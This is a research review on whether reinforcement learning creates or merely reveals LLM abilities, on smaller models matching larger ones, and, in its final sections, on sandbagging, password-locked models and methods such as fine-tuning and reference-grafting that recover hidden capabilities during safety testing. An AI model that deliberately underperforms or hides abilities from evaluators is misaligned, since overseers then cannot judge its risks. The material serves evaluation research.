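In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. The trained models did better when k was 1, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them at tens to hundreds of samples. The same happened on code and on visual problems, where the starting models had already been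 tuned.

In one set of experiments they trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves and followed it over time.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 450 steps of GRPO | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 training steps, the model had lost almost nothing at pass@256 compared with the base model, and it scored slightly higher on MATH500. Three of the six RL algorithms tested also finished marginally above the base model on Omni-MATH. The loss became clear only with more training. The data therefore firmly support the claim that RL mostly makes successes more frequent, but whether it also narrows the range of problems the model can solve depends on the run.

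A model sampled many times can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For AIME 2024 the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass every test.

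On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved.

By this measure, RL itself leaves a large elicitation gap. On Omni-MATH, the base model scored 10.2% with a single answer and 69.1% with 256 attempts. Training it with GRPO for 150 steps raised the single-answer score by about a quarter of that difference.

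### Why a high pass@k may be useless

A user can't submit 256 answers and count only the best one. If only three of the 256 are correct, a majority vote will probably miss them, and a check that accepts 1% of wrong answers will let through almost as many wrong answers as right ones. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to assess its practical usefulness.

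If a reliable check can pick out a correct answer from k samples, pass@k measures performance that a user can actually get. A programmer with a complete test suite has such a check, and so does an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. The relevant k for safety therefore depends on how many attempts a model could make without being stopped. A misaligned model could benefit from an ability that appears once in 256 samples if it can test its plans unnoticed, but probably not if it has only one chance.

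### A task where selection falls far behind

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, got a very different result when they trained Qwen2.5 7B to write SVG files, which describe a picture as code for shapes and colours. The reward was zero if the code failed to produce a picture, and otherwise measured how well the picture matched its caption according to SigLIP, a neural network that compares images with text. Training raised the model's score for accuracy on details such as colours, positions and numbers of objects from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

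They then compared best-of-n on checkpoints saved during training. The later checkpoints' lead over the step-30 checkpoint shrank slowly as n grew. Linear extrapolation put the crossing points between 10⁶ and 10⁸ samples. Under the best-of-n formula, that many samples corresponds to a shift of about 13 to 17 nats, which is more than selection can practically reach.

Those crossing points are extrapolations, and the step-30 checkpoint had already received some RL. With pass@k, two models that can both solve a problem will eventually reach 100% on it, so their curves have to meet, whereas picture scores can keep rising. SigLIP provided both the training reward and the score in this comparison, so it can't show whether the pictures improved as much as their scores. A neural network's score for a picture is closer to a reward model's output than to a unit test result, although Chen, Zhang and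 colleagues call the reward verifiable.

Still, the base model did poorly on this task, and RL improved it on several other measures too. Selection works best when good answers are already fairly common, which is more likely for school mathematics than for drawing pictures with code.

### Sampling that imitates RL

If RL mainly raises the probability of answers the model was already likely to give, a better sampling method might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which aims to draw a complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the answer's probability under the base model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the ideal RLHF distribution with log p as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Because the reward comes from the base model's own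 probabilities, power sampling needs no checker, but it only helps if likely answers tend to be right.

Lowering the sampling temperature isn't equivalent to power sampling, because it sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, power sampling chooses the first opening 57% of the time, because it leads to the most likely complete answer. Sharpening the choice of opening separately would select it only 31% of the time.

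Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates the distribution. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favouring the one with the higher p^α after correcting for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each. Karan and Du reported that the method nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and sometimes beat it on tasks outside GRPO's mathematics training, such as writing code. Its answers were also more varied than GRPO's.

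This rewriting is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that ran 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by rewriting near points where the model was unsure of the next token.

On harder problems, power sampling has fallen well short of RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the Qwen3 4B base model with GRPO and compared several ways of recovering the gain. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, slightly below ordinary sampling, while RL reached 23.1%. Power sampling did worse partly because it often produced repetitive text or reached the length limit before giving an answer. Karan and Du used different models, so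 this result limits their claim but doesn't refute it.

### What a few tokens can do

Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL models side by side. Where the models' most likely next tokens differed, they took the token from the RL model, and elsewhere they sampled from the base model. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone got 10.0% right and the RL model 19.3%. The mixture got 18.4% right, achieving about 90% of the RL model's gain over the base model, although only about 4% of its tokens came from the RL model.

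Some of this gain came from the first word. The RL model always began in much the same way, and forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's most likely token at the later points where the two models differed raised accuracy only to 14.7%, so most of the remaining gain depended on the RL model's specific tokens. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce that gain either.

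A small share of tokens can still make a large contribution. A weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's move at two critical points may win a game while choosing nearly every move alone. Each borrowed token also changed what the base model wrote next, and the mixture's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. The same caution applies to the token counts from Lin and colleagues.

The mixture also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the RL model. It runs both models at every step, so it helps locate the gain but doesn't offer a way to replace training with less compute. But it shows that RL's higher single-answer accuracy is possible without all of the loss in variety.

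### Training a model for selection

Ordinary RL rewards a model for its average answer, even if the developer plans to draw many answers and keep the best. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, show the drawback on an instruction-tuned coding model. When they used GRPO to reward the share of tests a program passed, pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, pass@1 fell to 9.2%, so RL can also leave a model much worse than it was before.

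Their alternative bases each answer's credit on the best score in each group it could belong to. Suppose the model writes three programs that pass none, half and all of the tests, and the developer will keep the better of two. The possible pairs have best scores of 0.5, 1 and 1. Each program's credit is the sum of the best scores of the pairs that contain it, divided by three, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.67. The half-working program gets no more credit than the useless one because neither can raise the best score of a pair that includes the best program. This removes some of the pressure to produce safe, mediocre answers.

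Bagirov and colleagues report that their training method scores up to 3.7 percentage points higher than other training methods when the best of k answers is counted, on average. A developer with a good way to check answers may therefore do better with both training and selection than with either alone.

### How the ranking changes with the task

Only the chat comparisons involve training on human feedback. In those, good examples in the prompt work nearly as well as tuning for single questions, but less well in longer conversations. The other comparisons use automatic rewards, which don't fit easily even within Shlegeris's broad sense of RLHF, so they are only indirect evidence about his premise.

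With automatic rewards, prompt search did best on tasks such as document search, where the model lacked instructions that someone could write down. RL did best on contest mathematics when the model gave a single answer. If the developer can check many answers reliably, sampling from the starting model can match or beat RL on mathematics and code. The exception is the drawing task, where RL did far better than any realistic amount of selection. None of these studies compares RLHF in the narrow sense with a thorough prompt search on difficult work, which is the comparison most needed to test Shlegeris's claim.

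### Does RL create ability or reveal it?

Shlegeris's argument is weaker if RL adds abilities, because the size of the original model is then a poorer guide to what the trained one could do. But added ability is hard to demonstrate, since a base model may have an ability even if no correct answer turns up in its samples. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Convincing evidence of new ability would be a trained model that reliably solves problems the base model fails even with far more samples than anyone could use in practice. Experimenters should also give the base model good prompts and worked examples, and check that the trained model isn't guessing. A task built on rules invented after pretraining would be better still, because the model couldn't have learned the solution from its original data.

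Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, so the base models might have done better than reported. They also showed that their test can detect added ability. A version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outscored its base model at every k they tested. This kind of training, called distillation, gives the model information from a teacher. A right-or-wrong reward provides much less information and can only reinforce something the model has already tried.

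The drawing experiment may lie between the two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a kind of implicit distillation, in which the language model gains visual knowledge from the network that scores its pictures. That could explain why RL seemed to add more in drawing than in mathematics.

A weaker piece of evidence from Yue and colleagues is that the base model could predict the RL model's answers to two AIME problems quite well. But their measure averages over tokens, so in a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a one-in-a-million probability raises it by only about 1.4%, even if the solution depends on that token. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such tokens matter. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution but didn't reliably make the choices that led to it.

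For mathematics and code, the evidence so far suggests that RL mostly reveals abilities the base model already has rather than creating new ones, at least in training runs of a few hundred steps. Much longer runs could give a different result. RL systems for games such as Go have gone far beyond their starting point, but a language model has vastly more possible outputs to explore, and most that stray far from its pretraining are nonsense and receive no reward. When Yue and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly at high k, but the base model still scored higher once k was large enough. They left open whether more training at a larger scale would change that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to theirs in its title, so the question is still disputed.

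## Evidence that a smaller model can match a larger one

The experiments in the last section compared methods on a single model, but Shlegeris's argument also depends on the claim that better elicitation lets a smaller model do a job that would otherwise need a larger one. This improves safety only if the smaller model is also less capable at whatever a treacherous turn would require.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

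The best-known evidence is from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, starting from GPT-3 models of the same sizes. Contractors then compared the models' answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, so the prompt made up only part of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors still preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 when the latter had the prompt. This comparison of a small RLHF model with a large prompted one is close to a direct test of Shlegeris's claim.

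But people's preferences on such requests aren't a good measure of general ability. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests, and questions and classification only about 18%. Many of GPT-3's poor answers also came from continuing the user's text instead of responding to it, and a small model that reliably attempts the task can easily beat a large one that often doesn't. For example, given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the large GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments.

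Ouyang and colleagues also ran standard language tests, giving every model a few worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for HellaSwag and overlap with reference answers for the other tests, all out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| SQuAD v2: answering questions about a passage | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
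| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

The extra training barely changed the small model's scores on three of these tests and made it somewhat worse at translation. So contractors preferred a model that was still much weaker than the large one at reading and translating, and Shlegeris's argument depends on this combination. But a developer who wanted good translation would still have had to use the large model, because RLHF hadn't brought out any more of that ability in the small one.

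### Measuring an improvement in pretraining compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a higher preference rate in chat. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the technique that produced it.

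A technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique, and C′ is the estimated compute that a model would need to perform as well without it. Both models are trained as efficiently as possible for their compute. If a prompted model performs as well as an unprompted one pretrained with five times as much compute, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

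Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they relied on published results. One result concerned verifiers, which are models that judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Training a verifier on human judgements of every step, rather than on whether the final answer was right, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. On the same test, a model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the 8-point improvement is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

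Published results often give only a lower bound on how much a technique helps. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that used a verifier to choose among 100 solutions did better on school mathematics problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

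| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per query |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | From about 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Examples with written reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | Up to 10 times |
| Best of 100 solutions, chosen by a verifier | More than 26 on school mathematics | About 200 times |
| A million samples instead of a thousand in programming contests | More than 100 | About 1,000 times |
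| InstructGPT's training | More than 3,900 for following instructions, more than 130 on a few language tests, none on many others | Unchanged |

The InstructGPT figure, which looks like strong support for Shlegeris, depends heavily on how one measures performance. It comes from the contractors' preferences, which the training was designed to satisfy, so Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. By the same measure, giving GPT-3 a good prompt was worth more than a 130-fold increase in size. Training it to imitate human demonstrations was then worth more than a further 30-fold increase, and RLHF more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying the last two gives 3,900, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains from combined techniques don't generally multiply.

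These large numbers may also reflect how little pretraining helps on the chosen measure. If making GPT-3 bigger barely improves its answers to customers, almost any useful technique will match an enormous amount of extra pretraining. Researchers also tend to publish tests that favour their own technique, which biases the estimates. The largest model in one comparison had too little training for its size, which made written reasoning look more valuable than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from written reasoning when they used results from newer models.

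Shlegeris's argument depends on how much smaller a model could be with the technique and still perform as well as the original did without it. Davidson and colleagues mention this quantity as an alternative definition of compute-equivalent gain. The two definitions agree only if the technique works equally well at every model size. Written reasoning usually helps larger models more, so a developer who shrinks a model also loses some of the technique's benefit. The possible saving is then smaller than the compute-equivalent gain measured on the original model.

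How much pretraining compute RLHF saves over prompting also depends on the ratio of their gains. If prompting were equivalent to 10 times more pretraining compute on some task and RLHF to 30 times more, a developer using RLHF would need about a third as much pretraining compute as one using prompting.

### Many attempts by a smaller model

A developer can also make up for a model's smaller size by sampling more answers from it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from the instruction-tuned 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and contest programming. The researchers checked the proofs with a proof checker, the programs with a set of tests, and the final mathematics answers against the known ones.

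The comparison gave both models equal compute, counting the operations needed to run them but not those needed to train them. The 70-billion-parameter model uses roughly nine times as much compute per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model is more efficient only if it needs fewer than about nine samples for each one from the larger model. At equal compute, the smaller model solved more of the mathematics problems and formal proofs at least once, while the larger model was almost always the better choice for programming contests.

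Whether a smaller model can match a larger one may depend more on the task than on how many problems the developer wants to solve. Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale, and found that curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. The smaller model therefore needs roughly a fixed multiple of the larger model's samples, whatever share of the problems the developer wants to solve.

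A user couldn't take advantage of the smaller model's lead in mathematics without already knowing the right answers. On competition problems, the share that the 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used majority voting or reward models to choose an answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Proofs don't have this problem, because anyone with the checker can discard the failures.

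Brown and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, on real software faults from SWE-bench Lite, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But a lower price doesn't prove that a model is smaller, and a programmer facing a new fault may not have a test to check the repair.

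Sampling can also fail completely. None of eight older models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved a single contest programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

### Counting the cost of training as well

A fairer comparison would include the compute that a developer saves by training a smaller model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison between a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a model about 14 times larger, using 500 competition mathematics problems. The smaller model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched for a good solution with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The larger model gave one answer.

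Suppose the larger model has M times as many parameters, and both models learn from the same number of tokens, T. Suppose also that a model giving one answer per query will write U tokens over its lifetime. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and writing takes about two. The smaller model can therefore use

M + 3(M − 1)T/U

times as much compute per query as it would for one answer before it becomes as expensive overall as the larger model.

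With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times as much compute on each query if it will generate only 16% as many tokens as it was trained on. If it will generate 22 times as many tokens as it was trained on, it can use only about 16 times as much compute per query, because the compute saved in training is spread over many more answers.

Snell and colleagues found that the smaller model did better on easy and moderately difficult questions, especially when it had few queries to answer. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, where extra attempts helped very little, or when there were many queries. They measured difficulty by how often the smaller model got a question right, so using extra attempts in place of a larger model worked best where the smaller model already had some ability. A company with a popular chatbot gets many queries, including hard ones, which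 gives it more reason to train a larger model.

The comparison left out some of the compute and extra training that the smaller system needed. The system allocated compute using an estimate of each question's difficulty, which Snell and colleagues obtained by sampling 2,048 answers per question. They also had to train the model to revise answers and check steps. They first tried a process reward model trained on solutions from GPT-4, but even simple best-of-n sampling exploited its mistakes, so they trained another on solutions from their own model.

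Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, compared models that differed much more in size. On MATH-500, the same 500 problems that Snell and colleagues used, a 1-billion-parameter model with the best search method they found beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which gave a single reasoned answer. A 3-billion-parameter model also beat it on AIME 2024. The small models usually had 4 to 256 attempts, and process reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters scored their steps or finished solutions.

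The system that beat the 405-billion-parameter model included a checker as well as the 1-billion-parameter model, and even the smallest of these checkers was larger than the 1-billion-parameter model. The checker can also use most of the compute. Suppose the small model writes 256 answers, each as long as the large model's single answer. Writing them takes about 63% of the compute the large model needs. Having a 1.5-billion-parameter checker read them all raises the total to about 1.6 times the large model's compute, and a 72-billion-parameter checker raises it to about 46 times. Liu and colleagues claim that their small models are more efficient to run, but whether this holds for a given system depends on the number of attempts and the size of the checker.

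The trade also depended on a suitable checker. With some checkers, step-by-step search did worse than a majority vote, and one checker gave high scores to short, wrong answers. On AIME 2024, extra attempts greatly increased the chance that at least one answer was correct, but only moderately increased the chance that the chosen answer was. MATH-500 is also fairly easy for strong models. One 72-billion-parameter model solved about three quarters of the problems in more than 80% of its attempts at each, so a small model's win there is weak evidence that it would match a larger model on harder tasks.

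Some of the small models got their ability from a much larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 when Liu and colleagues gave it extra attempts, but it had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. This kind of training still requires somebody to build the larger model first.

### What OpenAI did with better training

Shlegeris's argument assumes a developer will use better elicitation to reach a fixed target with a smaller model. OpenAI faced such a choice in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

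Epoch AI, a research organisation, attributes the change to the methods behind "reasoning" models, which researchers developed around September 2024. These methods improve a pretrained model with much more training on reasoning tasks, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that they let developers use a tenth of the pretraining compute without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.

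GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, and set a new state of the art when it came out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied its new training methods to a smaller model as far as it could, and lacked the time and compute to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. This supports the claim that better training can substitute for size, though most of the evidence concerns reasoning training and not RLHF in the narrow sense.

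Competition helps explain why OpenAI hurried. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. On this account, OpenAI used a smaller model because it was the quickest way to a better product. Its total compute for research and development probably rose, since Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on this at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

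Scaling up pretraining still improved performance. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated the relationship between compute and test scores from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this relationship predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Developers mostly preferred smaller models because other kinds of training improved performance for much less money.

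That advantage was likely to shrink as the new kinds of training became expensive too. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this training tenfold every four months, and argued that such growth couldn't last much more than a year. It therefore expected OpenAI to train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5.

Better post-training improved frontier performance with less pretraining than that performance would otherwise have required. If a model's most dangerous latent abilities depend mainly on pretraining, GPT-5 may have been safer than an equally capable model built by pretraining alone. It doesn't follow that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4.5, or that OpenAI would have built the larger alternative without the new methods.

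### Whether the smaller model is weaker elsewhere

A smaller model that matches a larger one on one task is more likely to be weaker on others if both models come from the same family and the technique that improved the smaller one is narrow. Davidson and colleagues note that extra pretraining tends to help with a wide variety of tasks, while many later improvements help in only one area. A small model that catches up by using a mathematics verifier has not improved at persuasion or biology. The InstructGPT results fit this pattern, since the small model did better on customers' requests but remained far behind at reading and translation.

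Comparisons that give the larger model only one attempt also leave much of its ability unused. In the headline results from Snell and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, the smaller model was much closer to its limit. Someone could later sample the larger model hundreds of times too, and it would probably score higher again. This suggests that the smaller model has less latent capability, even though the two scores are equal.

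The inference is weaker when a technique improves many abilities at once. Davidson and colleagues say that agent software, which lets a model plan, act and correct its mistakes, helps with many kinds of work. A model would need the same skills to carry out a treacherous turn. Training that makes a smaller model better at programming may also make it better at breaking into computers.

Parameter counts and training compute are only rough guides to ability when comparing models from different developers. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies. Data quality and distillation can also make a small model more capable than its size suggests. If a larger model wrote part of the smaller one's training data, it isn't obvious how to count the smaller model's training compute.

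A smaller model is also easier for other people to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, through open models that can run on a personal computer. A developer who gets dangerous performance out of a small model and publishes its weights may therefore do more harm than one who keeps a larger model secure.

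To test the safety argument properly, researchers would start with a small model trained by RLHF and a larger prompted one that do some useful job equally well. They would then try as hard as they could to bring out each model's ability at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, using further training as well as prompts. If the smaller model remained clearly weaker at all three, its size would be a safety advantage. None of the size comparisons above included this second step. The closest evidence is InstructGPT's low scores in reading and translation, which come from models that were far too weak to attempt a treacherous turn.

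## Safety testing and models that hide what they can do

To judge whether a model is safe to release, a developer has to find out how good it could be at hacking, persuasion or planning. The most convenient test is to prompt the model with relevant tasks and score its answers. But a low score may only mean that the prompts were poor, and people who get the model later may draw out more ability with a stronger method.

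*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights. The model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy scored higher than human experts.

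How thorough a test should be depends on what other people will be able to do with the model. Customers of an online service can usually change only the prompt and the number of samples they draw. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples or rewards they choose. Testers who only prompt the model may conclude that it lacks an ability that someone with the weights could easily bring out.

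A misaligned model could recognise that it is being tested and sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to appear safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also mentions less dramatic causes, such as a developer trying to remove a dangerous ability from a model but only suppressing it. A dishonest developer might hide an ability on purpose, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding how much its cars polluted.

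### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, and even in those they can't be sure how much the model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore created their own cases by training capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password reveals a model's full performance, so the researchers could measure how much of that performance a method for drawing out abilities recovered without the password.

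One password-locked coding model had 7 billion parameters but imitated a 1-billion-parameter model unless its prompt contained a password. Other locked models worked on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, and explaining what is wrong with a program.

The simplest way to unlock such a model is to fine-tune it on good answers from another source. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives less information and is easier to memorise. On code critiques, this fine-tuning never reached the performance that the password revealed. The model had learned its best critiques through preference training, which worked better than imitating reference critiques.

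Demonstrations from one area often unlocked others. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the other branches, and training on one subject sometimes unlocked another with a different password. This is encouraging for testers, who will rarely have demonstrations of every dangerous task.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests, such as Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

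A tester who lacks good demonstrations, especially when the model is better at the task than any available expert, can still use RL if they can recognise a good answer. In one simple version, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems and was then trained on its 64 best answers, and this cycle was repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability on code and critiques, provided that the model's answers without the password weren't too bad. It did worse on mathematics, where the weak model was very poor, and failed completely on a model that produced random text without the password.

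RL fails in such cases because the model produces too few good answers to reinforce. If one answer in 10,000 is correct, a batch of 640 will contain no correct answer about 94% of the time. Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that researchers can also make a model resist RL-based elicitation. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, however, quickly recovered the suppressed ability.

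Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. In these experiments the weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, which helped RL unlock the ability. The strong behaviour also came from recent training on the same tasks, so it may have been unusually easy to bring back. As a partial check, Greenblatt and colleagues built very small models that learned the password rule from the start of their training. These took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small.

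### Prompting, fine-tuning and editing activations

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several ways of recovering abilities that models hide. One was activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities but steering could not. On writing code, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning for safety tests.

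Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how people had used it. They collected activations from a model when it answered honestly and when it hid its ability, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference gives a direction, v, which they scaled to have length 1. If h stands for the activations at some layer, h·v is a single number that shows how far they lie along that direction. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces that number with t, its average value when the model is honest:

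h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

The first subtraction removes the existing value, and the last term adds the honest one. The rest of the activations stay the same.

In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the number was about −28 when the model was hiding its ability and 68 when the password unlocked it. Accuracy stayed low until the researchers raised the number to roughly 30, then rose sharply, so a smaller change would appear to do nothing. Setting the number to zero, another common edit, recovered only about a third of this model's hidden performance on average.

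Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of hidden performance that each method recovered across the models. A figure above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password.

| Method | What it changes | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | Activations at five layers | 94% to 101% |
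| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Weights | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the same number to zero | Activations at a few layers | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise | Weights | 0% to 3% |

Grafting matched fine-tuning without training the model, and a handful of paired examples was enough to find the direction. It also worked on three models that specialise in code, but recovered only 39% on a general model that hid its coding ability.

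However, while grafting doesn't need correct answers, it does need examples of the model behaving honestly, which may be just as hard to get. In most of these experiments, the researchers got them by using the password, which a real tester wouldn't have. Without it, they recovered only about 28%. A tester could take the examples from a harmless subject, because a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But the examples must come from a model that hides its abilities in the same way. A direction from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to underperform.

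Other results make it harder to recommend any one method. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Putting five worked examples in the prompt gave accuracies of 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning gave only 28% and 18%. Niyigaba and colleagues describe drawing their demonstrations from a general-knowledge test, whereas the released models hide answers about hazardous subjects, which may partly explain fine-tuning's poor result. Results also varied a lot between fine-tuning runs.

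They got the opposite result with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that underperformed only because it was instructed to. Five worked examples lowered its accuracy on the general-knowledge test by about 9 percentage points, while full fine-tuning raised it by 44. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the examples raised accuracy by 46 points and fine-tuning by 36. A tester who used only one of these methods would have badly underestimated at least one model, so it makes sense to try several and go by the highest score.

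A high score can mislead too. Some of the models from Hofstätter and colleagues had extra training, called circuit-breaking, that disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. On one of these, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues scored only the answer letter the model ranked highest. The figure fell to 35% when the model generated free-form text, much of which was incoherent. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, grafting recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the password still unlocked the ability.

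### An audit with innocent models

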